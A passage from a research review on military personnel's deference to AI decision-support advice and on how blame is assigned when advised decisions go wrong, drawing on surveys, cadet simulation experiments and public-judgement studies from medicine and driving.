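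This wording measures what trainees think is fair, not what they expect to happen. A trainee who ranked the manufacturer first might still expect the military to punish the operator, because it has authority over the operator but not the manufacturer. One who ranked the commander first might doubt that anyone would ever charge a commander. Trainees also could not indicate that a party bears no responsibility, and their rankings do not show how much more responsible they considered the first party than the second.

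### Dutch defence staff and American soldiers

People may be readier to blame a machine if they see it as an agent with its own aims, and that could leave less blame for its operator. Verdiesen's *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017) tested the first step of this idea on 239 military and civilian staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Each respondent read about a human-controlled drone, an autonomous weapon, or an autonomous weapon that could plan and set its own goals. The actions and outcome were the same in every version.

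Verdiesen's respondents attributed more agency, meaning thought, goal-setting, free will and achieving goals, to the autonomous weapon than to the human-operated drone, even when the text mentioned no special abilities. Verdiesen had expected military personnel to see the weapon as just another tool. Perceived agency correlated with trust, confidence, support, expectations, fairness, anxiety and respect for human dignity. Blame was not among these attitudes, so the result does not show that staff who see a machine as an agent would excuse the person in charge of it.

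For *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) interviewed eleven people with operational, legal and technical roles in the Dutch military and examined three policy documents. He concluded that responsibility structures are deeply embedded in the culture of the Royal Netherlands Army, but that autonomous weapons would erode accountability in the reviews that follow their use. Reviewers who cannot reconstruct why a system fired might find nobody at fault, or they might blame the one person whose approval is in the log.

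Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, surveyed more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, between December 2023 and September 2024. In their introduction, they ask whether the operator, the commander or the programmer is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but their published summary reports no answers. According to the summary, soldiers wanted the system to explain its output and wanted commanders and operators to have control throughout an attack, including an emergency stop. Soldiers could want these things because they expect to answer for the system, or only because they want to avoid friendly fire.

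The study's most precise figures have the same problem. In one questionnaire, 22 soldiers stated how confident an AI would have to be before they acted, and on average they required 70 to 80 per cent. If they cared only about blame and took the AI's confidence at face value, the threshold formula implies that they expected 2.3 to 4 times as much blame for wrongly following the AI as for wrongly overriding it. But soldiers who feared no blame would give the same answers if they thought a wrongful strike was 2.3 to 4 times as bad as a missed target.

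### Officers' own accounts

An officer's published account can show how that officer remembers a decision, but not how common the experience is. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He remembers immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

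No AI was involved, but Ramos was in much the same position as an officer whose software, drone video and staff all agree. Under the reasonableness test that Gary Corn described to CNN, Ramos could have argued that several sources supported the same conclusion. By his account, he took responsibility for the decision instead. This is good evidence that he felt responsible and was ready to be held accountable, but it does not show what punishment he expected. An officer might speak up at once because he thinks he deserves to lose his command, or because he knows that superiors are harder on excuses than on mistakes.

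Ramos was also writing seventeen years later, in an article arguing that humans should keep control of lethal decisions, and a story about taking responsibility for one suits that argument. He doesn't object to advice from machines, and thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome. Officers who blamed a sensor or a subordinate have less reason to write about it, so published testimony probably overrepresents those who accepted responsibility.

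Officers also hear about accountability from their institutions. Veñegas, in *From hardware to algorithms*, introduces a podcast in which Australian defence officials discuss AI that supports human judgement while "keeping commanders accountable for outcomes". Taken literally, this is stricter than Corn's test, because a careful officer can still have a bad outcome. But the podcast summary does not set a disciplinary rule or show whether Australian commanders believe the message.

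### Candour, samples and scenarios

None of these studies asked about expected blame, and they would be uncertain guides to it even if they had. Officers belong to a profession that prizes accepting responsibility, so they may be reluctant to admit that they would follow a machine to protect their careers. Lushenko removed identifying details from his data, which should help, but he also notes that leaders' expectations can shape what service members are willing to say about AI. His war-college sample is a convenience sample that does not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy. Almost all of Galliott and Wyatt's trainees were between 18 and 24, and probably few had faced an inquiry into a decision of their own. In Verdiesen's experiment, 32 more people completed the version with the plain autonomous weapon than the version with the human-operated drone, possibly because some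 who had expected a survey about autonomous weapons quit when they read about a drone. People answering questions about a hypothetical scenario are also usually rested, have time to think and will not face the victims' families or an investigator. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey does not reproduce the stress of a crisis, and it is unclear whether that stress would make officers think more or less about blame.

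### Asking about expected blame directly

No researcher appears to have surveyed service members about what they think would happen to them personally if they followed bad AI advice or overrode good AI advice. A good question would describe a particular decision and have respondents estimate a probability, for example: "You approved a strike that the system recommended. The truck was carrying a family. How likely is it, from 0 to 100 per cent, that you would lose your command?" Further questions would cover a reprimand, a poor evaluation and a court martial, since an officer may consider a trial very unlikely but a ruined career quite likely.

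A matching question would describe an officer who refused a recommended strike on a truck that did carry rockets. Suppose an officer puts the chance of losing command at 60 per cent after the wrongful strike and 20 per cent after the missed one. If this officer cared only about keeping command, they would follow a recommendation to strike when the probability that the truck carried rockets was above 60 / (60 + 20), or 0.75.

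To show whether the officer's concern is the machine or the dead civilians, the survey would also need versions of these two questions in which the system advised holding fire and versions with no system. Suppose the officer expects a 70 per cent chance of losing command after a wrongful strike without AI advice, 60 per cent if the system recommended the strike and 85 per cent if it advised against it. The officer then expects that following the system's advice would lower the risk by ten percentage points and overriding it would raise the risk by fifteen. If all three answers were 70 per cent, the officer would fear wrongful strikes but would not expect the system's advice to affect the blame.

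Researchers could also ask what would happen to "another officer of your rank". Respondents may be franker about a colleague's fears than about their own, although some may believe they would escape a punishment others would receive. The questions should state whether an investigation takes place, because otherwise an officer who predicts little punishment could be expecting either leniency or that nobody will find out.

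To check whether officers' expectations are accurate, researchers could put the same cases to the people who would decide the consequences, such as senior commanders and military lawyers. If officers estimate a 60 per cent chance of losing command, but only 15 per cent of their superiors say they would remove an officer in that case, the officers are probably too pessimistic. However, superiors may act differently from how they say they would when a real strike is in the news.

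Lushenko's method could test whether consequences for commanders affect trust. Researchers could add a tenth feature to each scenario, describing what happened to the last commander who relied on the system and got a bad result: an inquiry cleared them, they received a reprimand, or they lost their command. If trust fell sharply when the commander had lost their command, while the system's precision stayed the same, fear of blame would be a likely explanation, although officers might also take the dismissal as a sign that the system was less precise than stated.

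## Experiments with cadets and soldiers who decide with AI advice

Researchers in Belgium, Australia and the United States have given military participants a machine's advice and recorded whether they took it, whereas surveys record only what soldiers say they would do. Nearly all the participants were cadets, and none of the experiments appears to have made them answer to a superior for their mistakes. F and O in the threshold model were therefore close to zero, and the results provide little evidence of how expected blame changes behaviour. They do provide a baseline for how far cadets defer to a machine, and how responsible they feel, when they have little blame to fear.

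### Drone operators with an aggressive or a conservative AI

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue had cadets play drone operators on a battlefield. On each trial, a cadet decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. Some trials were morally hard and others had an obvious answer. Each cadet completed one block of trials without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

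The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally hard trials. A commander in the field might defer to a machine to protect their career, but these cadets had no such reason. They may have treated the advice as information about the scene, or assumed that the experimenters wanted them to use it. People therefore sometimes defer to an AI even when nobody stands to be blamed.

The experiment also measured the cadets' sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an outcome by one's own action. An explicit measure asks people how responsible or in control they felt. The usual implicit measure asks them to estimate the time between an action and its result. As *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) describes, this interval seems shorter when people press a key on purpose than when they make a similar but involuntary movement.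 Psychologists call this effect intentional binding and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) reports the size of the effect in an earlier experiment. Participants pressed a key that could give another person a painful electric shock, then estimated the delay between the keypress and a tone. Their estimates averaged 367 milliseconds when they had chosen freely and 426 milliseconds when an experimenter had given the order.

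The drone operators' explicit ratings of responsibility were lower when they decided with either AI than when they decided without AI. Their implicit sense of agency was higher in morally hard trials than in easy ones. These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons.

The two measures can also diverge because they capture different things. A rating prompts people to think about who else contributed, so a cadet can reason that the AI deserves part of the credit or the fault. Estimating an interval in milliseconds leaves much less room for such reasoning. Caspar and colleagues warn that self-serving bias distorts ratings of this kind. They also cite evidence that binding is stronger when a choice means something to the person making it. This may explain the rise in the hard trials, since there is hardly a choice to make when the right answer is obvious.

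Working with a machine may move the two measures in opposite directions. People who worked with an artificial agent reported less control but showed a stronger implicit sense of agency, according to a machine-generated summary of *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*. This evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to use either measure as a substitute for the other.

Neither measure shows how much blame people expect. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on agency, describes people's agency over their own actions as a basis for legal responsibility. But an inquiry could still punish an officer who felt little control over the decision.

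### Four seconds to decide

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, gives a better idea of how much felt responsibility changes. It tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, again in the role of drone operators. In the hard trials, an attack would kill enemies but might well harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could expose allied troops to danger. In the other trials, an attack was either clearly justified or clearly wrong.

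Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and four seconds in the rest. They worked both with and without AI, and the AI gave its recommendation after they had studied the scene but before they decided. After deciding, they saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for their decision, from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible").

The average rating was 75.22 without AI and 69.11 with it. This drop of about six points is statistically reliable, but it is only 3 per cent of the 200-point scale. Time pressure had a smaller effect, lowering the average from 73.26 to 70.82 overall and from 73.82 to 70.28 in the hard trials. Participants saw the decisions as mostly their own, even with AI advice and four seconds to choose.

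Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI. Participants attacked in 95.8 per cent of trials where an attack was justified, 60.25 per cent of hard trials and 1.82 per cent of trials where an attack was wrong. The paper reports no effect of time pressure or AI on these rates, but this does not rule out greater reliance. If the AI recommended attacking in some hard trials and holding back in others, participants could have followed it every time without much change in the overall rate.

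Responsibility ratings were lower under time pressure, averaged across the blocks with and without AI. The paper treats this as support for the idea that hurried people rely too much on machines, but people who have four seconds to choose may feel less responsible simply because they have no time to think.

Salatino and colleagues also connect the lower responsibility ratings with AI to people's willingness to blame machines, but felt responsibility is easy to confuse with expected blame. Suppose two cadets both move the slider from 75 to 69 because they think the AI was partly at fault. One expects a board of inquiry to agree and go easier on him. The other expects the board to ignore the AI because hers is the only name on the approval. Their ratings are identical, but only the first cadet expects less blame for following the AI.

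A second slider could measure expected discipline separately from felt responsibility. Researchers would need both answers, because an operator who feels less responsible may check the video less carefully, even if he is certain his superiors will punish him for a mistake.

### Orders, rank and the sense of agency

Military life may affect the sense of agency before any AI is involved. The 2020 study by Caspar and colleagues used the same kind of shock task. Participants sat in pairs and could earn money by giving shocks. A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds.

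The first experiment compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year officer cadets in Belgium. The civilians gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they followed orders, which suggests that orders weakened their sense of agency. The cadets' estimates showed no reliable difference. Whether a captain in uniform or a scientist in civilian clothes gave the orders did not matter. Caspar and colleagues suggest that for people who regularly take orders, acting freely can come to feel much like obeying.

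A second experiment compared 28 junior cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets, who had about five years of officer training and the rank of lieutenant. Like the civilians, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose for themselves than when they obeyed orders. The junior cadets and privates showed no reliable difference. Caspar and colleagues think officer training may restore the sense of agency, because it teaches people to be accountable for their own actions and those of the troops they command.

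If they are right, being accountable is connected to feeling responsible, and an officer who has learned to expect questions about his decisions may feel more strongly that they are his own. The evidence is indirect, however. The study compared different people at one point in time, and the senior cadets had master's degrees while privates needed only an elementary school certificate. When choosing freely, the senior cadets differed significantly from the privates but not from the junior cadets. Selection is a less likely explanation for the difference, since the junior cadets who stayed in the military had a lower sense of agency than those who left. The scores also compare each person's estimates with that person's own average, so they don't reliably show whether one group has a stronger sense of agency overall.

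Caspar and colleagues did not ask what punishment anyone expected. Partners in their experiment swapped roles halfway through, so someone who gave many shocks could expect to receive many in return. This was the closest thing to a personal consequence, but retaliation by a partner is different from being judged by a superior who asks for reasons.

The results also make it harder to use cadets as stand-ins for commanders. The person who approves a strike is usually an officer with years of training in accountability, while many cadets are at the stage where Caspar and colleagues found the weakest sense of agency, so adding AI could affect the two groups differently.

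### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian team (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) tested whether trainee officers would take any notice of an AI. The concern behind the experiment was some ethicists' fear that soldiers who can blame their technology when things go wrong will be less careful. A related idea is "moral buffering", in which people hand a decision to a machine to spare themselves guilt or blame.

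*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and took out either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or a camera. The trainees had orders to fire only on "positive identification of hostile intent". Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software would add, and the researchers made some labels wrong.

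The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the correct decision. The researchers suspected that the first 54 trainees had seen the objects too clearly, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

The labels may still have had an effect. In the blurred clips with a rifle and military clothing, the statistical model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 69.6 per cent without a label, 87.3 per cent with a wrong label and 90 per cent with a correct one. Even the gap of almost 18 points between no label and a wrong one was not statistically significant, so an experiment with only 27 people could easily miss a smaller effect.

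The trainees' own accounts also suggest that they noticed the labels. When a label was wrong in the blurred clips, trainees said in 45.2 per cent of responses that it had affected their decision negatively. Many reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. The trainees had also heard at the start that labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. In the field, such a warning could also raise the expected blame for following the AI, because an officer who had received it would find it harder to argue that relying on a label was reasonable.

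Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that in the clear clips, 96.1 per cent of decisions were correct when the right choice was to hold fire, compared with 68.9 per cent when it was to shoot. But the estimates from their statistical model conflict with that conclusion. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if the person had a rifle and 32 per cent if the person had a camera, which means the trainees would shoot the person with the camera about two times in three.

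The percentages fit the model if they mean that 96.1 per cent of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot were. On this reading, nearly a third of the shots hit an unarmed person. An officer facing the 9-to-1 penalties in the threshold model should make far fewer such mistakes. The trainees faced no inquiry, which may have made them readier to fire. But the camera had an unusual shape and they had colleagues to protect, so they might have been just as quick to shoot if they had expected one.

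The experiment could not test the fear that soldiers will use AI as an excuse, because the trainees had done nothing they needed to excuse. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments brief participants on more serious stakes, partly to see whether they then shift "blame" onto the machine. Such a briefing might make participants feel more guilt, but they would not expect blame unless they also believed that somebody would hold them to account.

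### Three months with a human or robot adviser

People may treat advice differently once they are familiar with the adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American cadets who each spent three months in a military course with the same adviser. 41 cadets had a humanoid robot and the other 21 had a person. The advisers helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets in a command-and-control simulation.

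The cadets then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. They chose from five options, ranging from one in which all the civilians survived and about six million soldiers died to one in which all the soldiers survived and about four million civilians died. After making a first choice, each cadet received advice to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and chose again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet made a final choice.

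The first recommendation changed the decisions of 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49 per cent) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48 per cent). After then receiving the opposite advice, 28 of these 30 cadets changed their decisions again. About two-thirds of cadets ended with their original choice, and most of the others ended with one that protected more civilians than their first.

The nearly equal rates for robots and humans are consistent with the cadets facing no blame for their decisions. An officer who fears blame and believes that "the analyst told me" is a better excuse than "the computer told me" has a reason to follow the analyst more readily. The cadets needed no excuse, so it did not matter to them which adviser would provide a better one. They might have treated the robot and the human differently if they had expected to explain their decisions to a superior.

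The cadets did have to explain their choices in writing, which is part of accountability. At each stage, no more than 8 per cent of the explanations said that the cadet was just following the adviser's orders. Most cadets wrote about the number of deaths, the protection of civilians or the duty of soldiers to bear the risks of war. Some openly distrusted the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

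Officers may still use AI advice as an excuse. The cadets were explaining themselves to researchers who had no apparent reason to punish them, and they may have been no more candid than officers answering a survey. An officer whose career depends on the explanation has much more reason to mention the AI. The advice may also have influenced the cadets without their realising it, in which case their explanations would be sincere but incomplete.

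The size of the shift is also uncertain. No group of cadets made the choice three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from rethinking the problem or guessing what the researchers wanted. All the cadets also received the advice in the same order. Their strong response to the second recommendation may reflect their own preference for protecting civilians as much as the adviser's influence.

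### Tested and untested advisers at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments and the one that measured reliance most directly. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were aged 25 or under, had attended university, and had completed the same experiment in 2022, three years before the cadets.

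Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, and the researchers hid parts of some aircraft. In most trials, after giving a first answer, participants received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained.

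The table shows how often they changed it, along with two measures of error from the easier trials with an AI adviser. The switching rates come from the article's main analysis, where the overall rates are 0.065 for cadets and 0.116 for civilians. Its descriptive statistics give higher rates of 0.14 and 0.23. In both sets, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians.

| Measure (per cent) | West Point cadets | Civilians |
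|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after advice, overall | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| Changed answer, adviser still being tested | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier trials | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| Rejected right AI advice, easier trials | 44.4 | 45.1 |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps, though they accept that their design can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of aircraft in practice, while the civilians managed 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. A gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. In trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per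 cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets may have learned more about AI's mistakes by 2025 than the civilians knew in 2022, and some of the gap could come from the cadets' general reluctance to change an answer.

The high rates for rejecting right advice are probably weak evidence of algorithm aversion. They seem to be shares of all the easier trials with an AI adviser, of which the cadets completed 516. If the advice was right in about half of those trials, cadets "rejected" right advice nearly nine times in ten. That is hard to believe, since they were good at the task, unless the figure includes trials in which the AI agreed with their first answer and they had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues caution that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

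The experiment gave the cadets no reason to fear a mistake, because they earned a small amount of course credit for finishing the survey, whatever their score. With both penalties at zero, the threshold formula gives no threshold, and a participant would choose whatever seemed more likely to be right. The cadets' behaviour is consistent with this. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference.

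A thorough testing record gives an officer two reasons to follow a system's advice. It raises p, the chance that the advice is right, and it lowers F, because relying on a well-tested system is easier to defend before an inquiry. The cadets faced no inquiry, so the first reason more likely explains their response. If officers in the field also defer more to certified systems, that could be sound judgement with no self-protection involved.

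Researchers could separate the two reasons by repeating the aircraft task and telling half the cadets that an instructor would question them about their errors, much as some experiments with civilians have done. They could also keep the adviser's accuracy the same and change only whether the academy had officially approved it. If approval increased switching only among the cadets who expected questions, those cadets would probably be using the approval as protection from blame.

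## Whom observers blame when advised decisions go wrong

The cadets who rated their own responsibility after deciding with an AI could not know how others would rate it. To find out whether officers are right to fear absorbing the blame, researchers need to ask the people who would blame them. Most such experiments give members of the public a short story that ends badly and ask who was at fault. Few of the stories are military, and the experiments that compare following a machine's advice with overriding it come mainly from medicine.

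### A pilot who cancels an approved strike

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, uses a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. The military is about to kill terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing when a child enters the missile's blast zone. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike, and the drone's pilot either launches the missile or cancels the strike. In other versions, an AI or an autonomous drone makes this decision. In the first of three studies, 720 people recruited online said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated the blame for it from 0 to 100.

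When the pilot was human, 26 per cent thought it wrong to cancel and 15 per cent thought it wrong to launch. The order was reversed for the machines, with 20 per cent objecting to cancelling and 28 per cent to launching. Blame showed a similar but small reversal. Malle and colleagues excluded readers who denied that a machine could make moral decisions (29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone), so the ratings of machines come only from people who were willing to judge one.

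In the next two studies, participants thought a strike about equally obligatory for the pilot, the AI and the drone, so the reversal did not arise from different expectations of humans and machines. Malle and colleagues suggest that the chain of command explains it, because launching carries out an approved decision, which excuses the pilot, while cancelling defies that decision. To test this, they wrote a version in which the pilot checked with his commanders and received full authority to decide. This authorised pilot received 8.5 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, compared with over 20 points more for the ordinary pilot. This reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

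The AI in this story makes the decision itself rather than advising an officer, so the results don't show how people would judge an officer who relied on an AI's advice. They do suggest that observers punish a person for departing from a course superiors have approved. Observers may therefore punish an officer for rejecting a target that headquarters has already endorsed, but not for rejecting one that software has merely suggested.

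The pilot's extra blame for cancelling also goes against the usual tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful failures to act. But these participants overwhelmingly wanted the strike, and they had read that a bombing was imminent. A commander looking at an unidentified truck would not know whether an attack was imminent, and neither would the people who judged the commander afterwards.

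### Sharing blame with a machine

Cars offer a closer parallel to advice, because a human and a machine can both contribute to a crash. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), a preprint by Awad and colleagues, reports that people blamed a machine driver less than a human one when a driver failed to intervene. It does not settle why, but conjectures that similar patterns may appear in other fields, including the military. Participants blamed the car about as much as they blamed its maker or programmer, so some may have used "the car" to mean the people behind it.

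This result may not generalize. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with experiments by Franklin and colleagues, in which participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied an AI that only assists. Their 746 participants read about a driver whose car had an AI warning system that was either active or inactive. After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible on a 200-point scale if the system had been active, and rated the system 47 points more responsible. The driver still scored 68 points higher than the system. When the driver avoided a crash, the two received roughly equal ratings. An officer in the same position might have to share credit for a successful strike with the software but take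 most of the blame for a bad one.

Longin and colleagues attribute the driver's lower rating to the AI, because a second study, with 194 people, found no significant effect when the warning system was an ordinary device. However, the driver's average rating in that study was 17 points lower when the device was active, and the confidence interval for this difference excludes zero. Much of the 28-point drop might therefore come from having any kind of warning system.

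The Belgian cadets and officers described earlier rated their own responsibility only about six points lower with AI advice, also on a 200-point scale. If observers excuse advised people more than those people excuse themselves, officers may expect more blame than they would receive. The comparison is loose, though, because the cadets and officers had just made simulated strike decisions, while the observers had read about a stranger's car.

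Blame also depends on how much the AI decides for itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about a person and an AI whose combined actions led to bank accounts being hacked. When the user ordered the AI to make money by hacking, participants gave the user 86.7 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 47.4. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI's blame rose to 73.7, but the user still received 49.7 despite having requested nothing illegal. Both figures barely changed when the AI also chose the goal.

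In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, which is closer to the situation of an officer who carries out a machine's recommendation. Participants consistently saw the human as the greater cause of the harm. But hacking a bank is an obvious crime, whereas a recommended target may look lawful. Carro and Lagnado also found that participants saw the user as less of a cause when the story included the AI's developer. This fits Elish's complaint that focusing on operators hides the designers' role.

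### When nobody can punish the software

Survey respondents can blame a machine, but a court or a board of inquiry can't. The philosopher John Danaher calls one result a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a harm but there is no suitable person to punish. He warns that they may then punish someone who does not deserve it.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) presented 307 participants from the United States, Japan and Germany with a hypothetical war crime. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot, either an experienced human or an AI that makes its own decisions, bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both cases. If people are as appalled by a machine's crime as by a human's, a general who blames the machine should not expect the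 public to stop caring who is held responsible.

Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as jurors in civil cases involving generative AI, including one about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself, and 36 per cent assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again, to see what happened to the AI's share.

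In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is calculated, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim rather than the company. Even the lower figure suggests that an officer should not count on the reduced responsibility that Longin and colleagues found. People may rate a driver as less responsible when they can assign responsibility to the AI, then as more responsible again when they have to choose among humans. A military inquiry can blame fewer parties than these jurors could, since it can discipline the officer but not the contractor.

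### Doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice

Medical experiments come closest to measuring the blame asymmetry, because they compare doctors who followed wrong advice with doctors who overrode right advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the main experiment, conducted in March 2020 with a representative sample of American adults. After exclusions for failed comprehension checks and other problems, 1,356 participants remained.

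Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system, which the hospital used routinely, recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the doctor's decision was a mistake whether or not it followed the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

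Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

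| Dose that harmed the patient | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, following the AI | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, overriding the AI | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual, following the AI | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual, overriding the AI | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The article gives the physicians' rating for the unusual dose with AI support as 60.07, which must be a misprint because the scale has only seven points. Its statistical tests imply a rating of about 6.1.

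In 2020, potential jurors rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it than if the AI had advised against it. The difference was the same for the unusual dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised the rating by only 0.68 points. The jurors therefore gave the AI's advice more weight than ordinary medical practice.

The AI's support gave less protection in the later American sample, adding only 0.42 points to either dose, about a third of the earlier effect. The pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues say, but they worded the question differently this time, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects a change in attitudes to AI.

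None of the four groups thought it significantly more reasonable for a doctor to reject the AI's recommendation than to accept it. All four thought accepting was more reasonable when the AI recommended the standard dose. When it recommended the unusual dose, Americans in 2020 slightly preferred acceptance, and the later samples showed no reliable difference.

Doctors who rejected the AI's advice and kept to standard practice gained no clear protection by doing so, which is evidence against Simpson's view that strange advice is easier to reject than to follow. But participants probably had no idea whether 4,500 milligrams of a cancer drug was an absurd dose, whereas an experienced officer reviewing Simpson's case of a tank sent into a town would have strong views about the advice.

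### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the AI's output while keeping the radiologist's mistake the same, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in a patient's chest.

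In the brain case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist when no AI was involved. That share fell by about six percentage points, to 50 per cent, when an AI had also missed the bleeding. It rose much more, by almost 20 points to nearly 75 per cent, when the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist disagreed with it.

Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported a clear scan. Only a third of them sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, perhaps because they inferred from the error rate that such bleeding is hard to see. Bernstein thinks people tend to regard AI as magic, but have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

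The AI's correct finding increased the penalty for an error made against its recommendation, as McLaughlin and Spiess assume in their model. Ozer and colleagues found no such effect in their survey experiments on public decision-makers and algorithms. The type of advice may explain the difference. When an AI finds a bleed, the radiologist could have seen it too, whereas a high risk score indicates only that a defendant is more likely than others to reoffend. A missed rocket launcher is more like the bleed, because it was also there to be seen.

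Observers also consider how a person came to disagree with the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up that Penn State says appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, gave 282 people the brain case with a correct AI warning. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. An officer who studied the drone video and noted an opinion before seeing the software's recommendation might get similar credit for independent judgement.

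### Which mistake would cost an officer more

The medical evidence suggests that when two mistakes do the same harm, observers punish overriding right advice more than following wrong advice. In the brain case, the risk of losing was about 75 per cent for overriding right advice and 50 per cent for following wrong advice. If an officer faced the same risks, following advice would be the safer choice whenever the advice had more than a 40 per cent chance of being right (50 / (50 + 75) = 0.4), so fear of blame would favour some deference.

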